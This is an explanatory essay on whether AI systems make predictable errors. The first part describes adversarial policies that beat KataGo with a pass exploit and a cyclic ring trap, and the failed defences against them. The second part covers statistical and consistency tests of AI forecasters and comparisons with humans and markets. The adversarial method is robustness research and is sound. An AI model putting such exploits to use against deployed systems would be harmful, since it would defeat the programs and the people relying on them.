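In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

The best Go programs are much stronger than any person. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the open-source program KataGo by two games to one, but only with a two-stone handicap. According to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 观察者网, he started the deciding game about 18 points ahead and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Most people in the Go world had still expected him to lose the match.

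KataGo is a good test of whether a system can be far better than people on average and still make errors that people can predict. Its judgements come from a single network that learned mainly by playing against itself, and its games have a clear winner.

### Learning from a copy

For any position, KataGo's network estimates how promising each possible move is and how likely each side is to win. The program then searches by trying a promising move on an imaginary board, then a promising reply, and using the network to evaluate the resulting position. It repeats this many times, concentrating on the moves that have worked out best so far. Go programmers call each repetition a visit. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

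In self-play, the program plays both sides. Gradient descent then adjusts the network so that its first guesses get closer to the moves the search selected, and its predictions of the winner get closer to the actual results. Search usually improves on the network's first guess, so each round of training gives the next a better starting point.

Self-play is a form of competition, and mistakes do lose games, but the opponent is a copy of the same network. If the network wrongly evaluates a certain kind of group as safe, the copy does too and doesn't attack it. Neither side loses a game because of the error, so training doesn't correct it. The same problem arises when language models trade a share that they all overvalue.

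Self-play training can leave errors in a Go program because it only looks for improvements on the way the program already plays, and it may never try the reply that would expose a fault. There was some reason to expect fewer errors, because in a two-player game with a winner and a loser, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. But that form requires each player to keep finding the best possible reply to everything the opponent has done so far.

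### An opponent trained to find faults

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo. The researchers froze KataGo's network, so only the adversary learned from its games against KataGo. When the adversary searched for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo, and the researchers gave it a stronger opponent each time it won often enough.

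A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this rule. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass when the scoring rules for computer Go made KataGo the loser. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of the games. The adversary estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6%, which was almost exactly right.

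Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo to stop it from passing too early, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version. But a new adversary they trained against that version found a more serious fault.

The new adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary starts to surround from the outside. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

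| KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

The adversary is bad at Go, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the adversary, and on a public server it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about the level of a beginner. Since amateurs can beat it, it does not defeat KataGo by simply being better at Go.

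Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, then studied the adversary's games and tried the method without help from a computer. He won 14 out of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server, a version of KataGo that other people ran. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Shin, playing normally, had needed a two-stone head start.

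Other people have since repeated the attack against several programs, and *Beyond the Board*, a post by the researchers, reports that amateurs can do it. These programs share the fault even though separate teams built them. A vote among the programs might therefore misjudge the ring too, for the same reason that panels of language models fail together.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions that contained rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retrained that adversary against the defended program and raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. The retraining took 8% as much computing as the defence.

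One retrained adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from those games to KataGo's training, and by May 2024 the same adversary won only 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring and won 75%, although KataGo had by then trained on rings for well over a year.

They also found a fault unrelated to rings. Go has a rule against repeating an earlier position. The adversary got KataGo to give away two stones when the rule would stop it from taking one back. The adversary won 91% of games this way against KataGo at 512 visits, but its win rate fell to zero after David Wu, KataGo's developer, added such positions to the training. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu reported that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the rule was in force.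 His best guess was that the network had overgeneralised from the vast majority of positions, where the rule makes no difference.

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Given a moderate amount of search, each new version of KataGo won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained against. But the adversary from the last round still won 42% of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits.

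The more informative test used an attacker from outside the nine rounds. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits after using less than 5% of the defender's computing. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the defence made this attack much harder. The defended KataGo was also weaker in ordinary play, where the undefended version won 66% of their games.

The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board exchanges information mainly with its neighbours. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local shortcut for judging whether a group was safe, such as passing a running count of empty points from stone to stone. That would work in a line of stones, but in a ring the count could travel all the way round and include the same empty points again, making the group look much safer than it is.

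Tseng and colleagues tested whether the convolutional design explains the weakness by training a Go program built on a transformer, the design behind language models, in which distant points can exchange information directly. Their project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the program as "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits. A retrained adversary won 78% of its games against the program at 65,536 visits, again by using a ring. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the program at 512 visits. The convolutional design therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a larger transformer might do better.

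With the design largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. A program whose only opponent has the same strength and way of reasoning may explore less, and so settle on a way of judging groups that works when it plays itself but fails badly on rings. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly by training a comparable program another way.

### Whether KataGo was ever efficient

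KataGo is not efficient relative to anyone who has read about the ring, because one predictable kind of error is enough to rule out efficiency. Such a person can predict that KataGo will overrate its chances once the opponent is surrounding a large ring of its stones, and can beat it by acting on that prediction.

It is harder to say whether KataGo was efficient before anyone had found the attack. It came out in 2019, and professionals used it as a training partner and to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either fault. Professionals at that time could not have said where KataGo would go wrong, so for practical purposes it was efficient relative to them. The same professionals could have beaten the unchanged program after an evening with the adversary's game records, because they would then have known about its faults.

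Years of losses by the world's best players were good evidence that people who tried to play better Go than KataGo would lose, but gave little indication of how it would handle someone who deliberately looked for positions that good players avoid.

People needed a machine and a large computing budget to find the fault in KataGo, but afterwards they could exploit it without a computer's help. Once they knew the method, KataGo was therefore inefficient even relative to unaided people. Anyone who claims that an AI is efficient relative to unaided people should check whether another system has already searched it for faults, and whether people could follow what that system found.

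The adversary's network was also much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40. Błasiok and colleagues proved that an ideal large network leaves few errors that a smaller one could detect, but their guarantee is an average over cases like those in training, where rings almost never occurred. An opponent in Go can also influence which positions arise, whereas someone who bets on the weather can't affect it. If KataGo misjudges one position in a million, an observer of ordinary games will hardly ever benefit from the error, but an adversary can steer every game towards that position.

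Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard than efficiency, which they call human robustness. Suppose someone who knows everything about a game picks a moment and asks an ordinary player to choose the next few moves in the program's place. The program is not human-robust if the player would consistently and deliberately do much better than it, without the benefit of hindsight. The player doesn't have to know when the program will fail, because someone else picks the moment. KataGo fails this test against the ring attacks even when the player is an amateur, because an amateur would make the right move virtually every time.

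The test shows how the presumption of efficiency can mislead. An amateur who watched one of these games without having heard of the attack would see that KataGo's ring was running out of empty points and that KataGo was not defending it. This analysis would be right, but the amateur would sensibly assume that KataGo's moves were better than they looked, because its odd moves had turned out to be brilliant in so many earlier games. The only warning sign would be that the position looked unlike those in normal games, and so unlike those KataGo trained on.

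### More search

KataGo uses search to check its initial evaluation of moves, which helps it avoid some errors. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move when searching with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. The adversary's win rate also falls as KataGo searches more.

But the search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches. It can correct the network's mistake only if it looks far enough ahead for the capture to become obvious, and the adversary can set its traps earlier. In games the adversary won against KataGo at 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in games against much less search. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at a million, and it still chose a losing move in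 all five.

These results bear on the argument that a capable system would find and fix its own errors. KataGo checks its network's moves by searching ahead, which turns a strong network into a far stronger player, but the search has the same blind spot as the network. Unlimited search would in principle remove every error, because the program could play out each line to the end of the game, but no realistic amount of search comes close to that.

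A defender of the argument can answer that KataGo is a narrow program. Its network can't store a record of past defeats or process a sentence such as "count the empty points around the ring". A human novice can learn to defend against the trick from a short explanation. A more general system might detect that it keeps losing in the same way, find the cause, and apply the lesson to rings of every shape.

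This is a fair objection to generalising from Go to all AI. Even so, Go was a favourable case for AI. KataGo was further above human ability than most AI systems have been in their own fields, the rules limit an attacker's moves, and every training game is against an opponent that is trying to win. A general system has advantages that KataGo lacks, but it also faces far more kinds of situation, and the language models that reviewed their own answers often missed mistakes they were capable of correcting.

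Tseng and colleagues tested versions of KataGo up to May 2024. Its developers have since released larger networks, so the attacks' published win rates don't describe the current program. Shin won in 2026 by keeping his early lead and avoiding fights, so his victories aren't evidence either way about the ring.

### Whether more varied opponents would help

If playing against a copy hides errors, a natural remedy is to add opponents that differ from the program, but how they differ matters.

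The chess program Stockfish improves through public testing. Volunteers lend computer time for thousands of games between the current version and a version with one proposed change, and the developers adopt the change only if it does well enough. This resembles market selection, since versions that lose have no further influence. Developers of smaller programs test in a similar way. In a forum thread, *New engine releases & news H1 2026*, the developer of the chess program Renegade reports that in 10,000 games against the previous version, the new one won 3,775, lost 1,199 and drew the rest.

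Such contests measure average strength well, but the two versions share most of their code and therefore most of their faults. A fault that neither version exploits doesn't affect the results. Even if a fault occasionally matters, the test may not detect a repair. If the fault turned a win into a loss once in every 1,000 games, removing it would raise the new version's score by 0.1 percentage points, but the margin of error in the Renegade test was about half a percentage point. An attacker who knew about the fault could exploit it in every game.

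AlphaStar, a program for the computer game StarCraft II that DeepMind presented in 2019, trained in a league instead. Its main players faced past and present versions of themselves and also "exploiters", some of which trained only to beat the current main players. An exploiter could succeed with a trick that would have failed against any other opponent. The adversary that beat KataGo is an exploiter, and KataGo had not trained against anything like it.

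Wang and colleagues name AlphaStar's league among the methods that might be more robust than self-play but would use more computing. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players, but this alone doesn't show that the league removed AlphaStar's exploitable faults. KataGo had an even better record against people before a program trained to attack it exposed such faults.

The nine rounds of attack and defence come closest to testing the idea in Go. KataGo faced opponents rewarded for finding its errors, and it was still open to new attacks afterwards. But the opponents were not very varied. Each started from the previous one, and all of them used a ring of some kind. KataGo's developer argues in his comments on *Beyond the Board* that this happens because an adversary with one working trick is under little pressure to look for another, so it settles on one or two faults more or less by accident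 and never finds the rest.

Traders in a market have to keep finding new errors, because correcting a price uses up the profit from it. The adversary has no such incentive, because it plays against a frozen network and can win with the same trick thousands of times. A league might imitate the market by updating the main player often, or by rewarding exploiters for beating that player in ways that no other exploiter has used.

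Over the nine rounds, training the attackers also took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less computing. It searches for a diverse collection of situations in which a program plays badly, and it doesn't have to train an adversary. Tseng and colleagues see faster ways of producing varied attacks as one route to a robust Go program. Another is to let the defender keep learning during an attack, so that the attacker has no fixed target.

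A program needs more variety in its training if it generalises poorly. KataGo's developer points out that rings differ in their size, in whether they contain a secure space, in whether the group inside is alive, and in many other ways. Ten such features with two options each would give 1,024 kinds of ring. If the program learned nothing about the other kinds from training on one, its opponents would have to find all 1,024, whereas a person who understands why the ring is in danger needs only one example.

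KataGo falls between these extremes, but the results suggest that it is closer to the first. It quickly learned to defend against each attack it had seen, then lost to variants that people find no harder to handle. More varied opponents would probably have exposed the ring weakness earlier, so their absence explains a good part of it. But KataGo also failed to generalize from the examples it did get, and more opponents can make up for that only by finding the remaining cases one at a time.

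## Testing an AI forecaster for predictable errors

Someone who suspects a fault in an AI's forecasts of elections or project delays can test for it by predicting the AI's errors in advance and comparing those predictions with the outcomes. An opponent can expose a fault in a Go program by beating it, but with these forecasts there is no game to win and often no market to bet in.

### Two statistical tests

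Suppose an AI gives each of 200 software projects a 40% chance of finishing on time. An observer knows that half of the teams missed their previous deadline. Of those 100 teams, 30 finish on time, compared with 50 of the other 100. In total, 80 of the 200 projects, or 40%, finish on time, so the AI passes a calibration check.

The observer can use a regression to look for a connection between the errors and the missed deadlines:

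y − f = a + bz.

Here y is 1 if a project finishes on time and 0 if it doesn't, f is the AI's forecast, and z is 1 if the team missed its previous deadline and 0 otherwise. If the AI is efficient relative to this observer, a and b should be zero, apart from chance. In the example, the average error is −0.10 for the teams that missed a deadline and +0.10 for the rest, so a = 0.10 and b = −0.20. If missing a deadline made no difference to the average error, chance would produce a b this far from zero less than once in 200 tries.

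The observer has to choose z beforehand. Someone who tries 100 irrelevant facts will find about five that look significant at the usual 5% level.

Often an observer can't reduce what they know to one variable but can make a forecast of their own, h. They can then test whether moving the AI's forecast part of the way towards theirs,

c = f + w(h − f),

makes it more accurate. If the AI is efficient relative to the observer, the best weight w is zero.

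Suppose the observer overreacts to missed deadlines, forecasting 10% for the teams that missed one and 70% for the others. The observer's average Brier score is 0.27, worse than the AI's 0.24. But with w = ⅓ the combined forecasts are 30% and 50%, which match the actual frequencies, and their average score improves to 0.23.

The best weight depends on only two quantities:

w = ½(1 − Δ/D),

where Δ is how much worse the observer's average Brier score is than the AI's, and D is the average squared difference between their forecasts. In the example, Δ is 0.03 and D is 0.09. An observer who is less accurate than the AI can therefore still improve its forecasts, provided D is larger than Δ. If D is smaller, the best weight is negative and the AI would do better by moving away from the observer's forecast, which is also a predictable error. The AI passes only if Δ equals D.

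A weight fitted to past questions can't make the score on those questions worse, so the improvement has to appear on new ones. Small improvements are hard to detect. In the example, the observer would need about 370 new questions for the expected gain of 0.01 to be twice its standard error. A tester with 50 questions would probably find no significant improvement, but that would be weak evidence that the forecaster is efficient.

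Testers get quicker results from questions that have already resolved, but the AI may have seen the answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a forecasting system that combines language models with web searches, and estimates that 1.65% of the system's search results contained information from after the supposed date of the forecast. Testers can avoid this problem by using questions that nobody can answer yet. *Prediction Arena* (2026), for example, has models trade real money on live prediction markets.

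### Contradictions between forecasts

Both tests need outcomes, which may take decades to arrive. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) instead look for contradictions between forecasts, which a tester can find immediately. They treat a model's probabilities as prices and calculate the largest profit a trader could guarantee whatever the outcome.

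The imagined trades are with an automated market maker. A trader who moves a probability from p to p′ gains ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives a claim a 50% chance and its negation 60%. The trader lowers these to about 45% and 55%. If the claim is false, the trader gains 9.6 cents on the claim and loses 8.6 cents on the negation. If it is true, the trader loses 10.6 cents on the claim and gains 11.7 cents on the negation. The profit is about one cent either way, so the model's inconsistency is 0.01.

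For any claim with probability p whose negation has probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This profit is zero if p and q add up to 1. A contradiction of the same size gives a larger profit near certainty. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is also ten percentage points short of 1, but they give a profit of 0.057. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure.

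They applied ten such checks to forecasters built on eight language models from 2024, using questions from forecasting websites and questions generated from news articles. The table gives the correlation between each forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| What should hold | Website questions | News questions |
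|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a claim get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If P implies Q, then Q is at least as likely as P | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "P and Q" lies within the limits that P and Q allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "P or Q" lies within the limits that P and Q allow | 0.14 | −0.24 |
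| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for a chain of three claims | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P equals the weighted average of "P given Q" and "P given not Q" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

These correlations arise partly because better models are better at both tasks. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The ten checks combined were only somewhat more informative than this test.

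A forecaster that knows nothing can pass seven of the ten checks by answering 50% to every question. It fails the two that multiply conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and the one about "Q but not P". Those three checks had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions, perhaps because a forecaster can't pass them just by being cautious.

### Why removing contradictions did not improve accuracy

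Paleka and colleagues built a program, ArbitrageForecaster, that corrects GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by making the trades that would profit from contradictions between them. It generates questions related to the one it has to answer, gets a forecast for each, and replaces the forecasts with the prices those trades would produce. It can also repeat the process on the corrected forecasts.

The program became more consistent on the rules it used, especially the one about negations, but its consistency on other rules and its accuracy did not reliably improve. It can still be inconsistent even on a rule it uses. If the model gives 50%, 60% and 70% to three successive rewordings of a question, the program compares neighbouring versions and gives about 55% to the first and 65% to the second, so its answers to the same question still differ.

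Suppose a model gives one type of event a 20% chance and its negation 80%, but such events happen 40% of the time. The probabilities add up to 100%, so no set of trades guarantees a profit, and the program leaves them unchanged. An observer who knows the true frequency could still pay 20 cents for shares worth 40 cents on average. Passing these checks therefore shows only that the model is efficient relative to an observer who knows some logic but nothing about the subject.

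The program also has no evidence about which of two contradictory answers is wrong. If a model gives a claim 50% and its negation 60%, the second answer implies a 40% chance for the claim, and the program produces a forecast of about 45%. This averages the model's two estimates, so any error they share remains. A logical inductor avoids this problem because its theorem prover eventually settles the bets, whereas ArbitrageForecaster receives no outcomes.

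Consistency checks are still useful where outcomes are scarce. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 of them for questions that resolve by the end of 2028. The checks also suit conditional forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asks whether AI can forecast how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party will win, so nobody will see what would have happened if the other had won. A tester can still check whether the model's conditional probabilities are consistent with each other, and checks of this kind were the most closely related to accuracy.

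### Contests with people

AI forecasters have recently become as good as some of the best human ones. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). About a month earlier, AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In the spring, a simple bot entered by Metaculus, the forecasting website that runs the Cup, finished 33rd of 1,130 (Metaculus, *AI forecasting in 2026*).

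Metaculus also runs the FutureEval series, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of ten bots. The scores compare the logarithms of the probabilities that the teams gave to the actual outcome. On yes-or-no questions, a 20-point lead for the professionals means they typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots, such as 61% instead of 50%.

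The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, a gap that Metaculus found highly significant. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they led by only 0.26 points in the summer of 2026. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

A result like this doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In the spring contest, the two teams had only 99 questions in common, and the professionals led by 1.25 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a lead of 4.87 points for the professionals to a lead of 2.37 for the bots. Metaculus warned readers not to call this a tie. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger.

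The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Its best AI system, from a company called Cassi, was statistically tied with the superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. However, the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for the difficulty of questions they never answered. Good Judgment, which has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It says that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small.

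### Why a tie is evidence against efficiency

Suppose the bots and the professionals are equally accurate. Then Δ = 0, and the formula for the best weight gives w = ½ unless they always agree. If both teams have a Brier score of 0.15 and their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the average of the two forecasts scores 0.14. A professional who has seen the bots' forecast can therefore improve it by averaging it with their own, so the bots aren't efficient relative to that professional. For the same reason, the professionals aren't efficient relative to the bots.

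A win doesn't answer the question either, because the loser's forecasts might still improve the winner's. The observer of the software projects lost to the AI by 0.03 but still deserved a third of the weight in a mixture of their forecasts. Contest organisers could test for this by fixing the weights for a mixture of AI and human forecasts in advance, then reporting how well it does on new questions.

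*AIA Forecaster* did something similar with market prices. On questions from heavily traded prediction markets, its system's Brier score was 0.1258 and the market price's was 0.1106 (lower is better). A combination that gave the system about a third of the weight was more accurate than either. If that improvement holds on new questions, the prices contained errors that someone with the system's forecasts could predict, even though the system was less accurate than the market. The 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets on five dates each, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 separate questions would.

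*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also found that combining a market price with a language model's forecast gave better predictions than the price alone. It studied markets where people bet on whether a company's executives will use a particular word when they discuss its earnings. The model helped most when the price was far from both 0 and 1.

A newer model may not even be efficient relative to its predecessor. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models questions from the prediction market Polymarket without letting them search for news. On questions that resolved after the end of June 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average Brier score of 0.192. The older Opus 4.1 did slightly better, at 0.183, and the difference was statistically significant. The gap was much wider on the 34 questions about geopolitics, where Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 and Opus 4.1 scored 0.102,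 though with so few questions luck may explain some of it. Someone with access to the older model could have used it to improve the newer one's forecasts.

### Contests with market prices

Half the questions in ForecastBench come from prediction markets and other forecasting websites, and entrants see the current price before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used the benchmark's public data to test whether entrants improve on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

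The comparison is a little unfair to entrants, because the benchmark uses the price on the day forecasts are due, while they see one from ten days earlier. But 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard also did no better than they would have done by copying the older price. ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5 on a 100-point index without seeing the price and 68.1 when they saw it. They would have scored 70.9 by copying it. These models therefore made errors that someone who trusted the price could have predicted.

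Cassi's system and the median superforecaster each beat the market when tested alone. Dominus calculates that chance would produce about two such results among the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market, but takes these two seriously because other people had singled them out beforehand. This reason is more convincing for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark had used as its human standard since 2024, than for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it was already doing well on the same leaderboard. However, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved.

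Developers report more impressive results from trading. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), one founder says an AI turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Luck alone probably doesn't explain a gain that large, though founders whose systems lost money had less reason to mention it. Such profits would show that the AI could predict errors in Kalshi's prices, but other people might still be able to predict the AI's errors.

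An AI that reads prices also benefits from the traders' competition. If it copies the market exactly, it will score the same as the market, and combining their forecasts won't improve accuracy, but it has only borrowed the traders' corrections. Good Judgment complains that an AI tied to market trackers will move whenever the market does, even when the market is overreacting. *AIA Forecaster* warns against using scores from systems that see prices to predict how they will do without them. For a single AI without a market, the relevant scores are the ones it gets without seeing prices.

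### A team of bots is not a single system

The FutureEval bots came from different developers, many of whom competed for prizes worth $50,000 in the spring contest. Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on questions the professionals didn't answer, then took the median of their forecasts on each yes-or-no question. Bots that forecast badly lost influence, as bad traders do in a market, and a single bot's mistake could hardly move the median.

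Selecting the best bots mattered. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots did 12.08 points worse than the professionals, while a team of the best ten did only 0.26 points worse. In the spring, the best bot alone was 4.51 points behind and teams of two to ten were about 2 points behind, although these differences could be due to chance. The professionals also did better individually than the team result suggests. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, and professionals took nine of the top ten places in the spring.

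Many bots combine several systems. Cassi's forecasts come from several models, and another model reviews their reasoning. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring contest, ran several research processes in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Metaculus's own bots are closer to a single system, since each gives a single model the same instructions and, usually, news from a search service. Only one of them reached the top 20 in the spring. A near-tie between two teams is therefore better evidence of what a group of competing systems can do than of what one model can do alone.

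### Paying outsiders to find faults

A developer could pay people to find predictable errors in an AI, much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. This could meet some of the conditions for a substitute for arbitrage, but someone looking for errors needs more access than a trader, who only has to see a price and place an order. They may need hundreds of forecasts, recorded before the outcomes, to tell a real error from bad luck. Dominus could examine 423,396 forecasts because ForecastBench publishes them along with its scoring code. Outsiders can't do such an audit if a developer keeps its AI's forecasts private.

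The incentives differ too. An arbitrageur's profit depends on the outcome, but someone who reports an error for a fixed reward is paid only if the developer accepts the report. The reward also has to exceed what that person could earn by keeping the error secret. The developer then has to act on the report. Dominus, for example, recommended that ForecastBench show the score an entrant would get by copying the market price, but only the institute can add that score.

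The developer could get closer to arbitrage by paying for more accurate forecasts instead of reports. It would publish the AI's forecast f, let an outsider replace it with c, and pay

K[(y − f)² − (y − c)²]

dollars after the outcome, where a negative amount means that the outsider pays the developer. Suppose K is 1,000 and the observer of the software projects lowers a 40% forecast to 30% because the team missed its last deadline. The observer receives $70 if the project is late and pays $130 if it finishes on time. If the true chance of finishing on time is 30%, the observer gains $10 on average. Anyone who changes a correct forecast loses money on average, so the developer doesn't have to judge who is right.

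Another outsider could then replace the 30% forecast under the same terms. The developer pays only for the overall improvement, so its total cost for a question can't exceed K times the AI's own Brier penalty, however many people take part. With the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, this scheme is the automated market maker that Paleka and colleagues use to measure inconsistency.

Small errors could still remain, as they do in Grossman and Stiglitz's market. Correcting an error of five percentage points would earn only $2.50 per question on average, so nobody would spend $100 on research to find the error unless it affected at least 40 questions or the developer raised K. Payments for long-term forecasts would also take years to arrive.

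Outsiders could correct the AI's published forecasts, as traders correct a market price, but this would not change the AI itself. To improve the AI, the developer would have to train it on the corrections and then test its forecasts before outsiders changed them.
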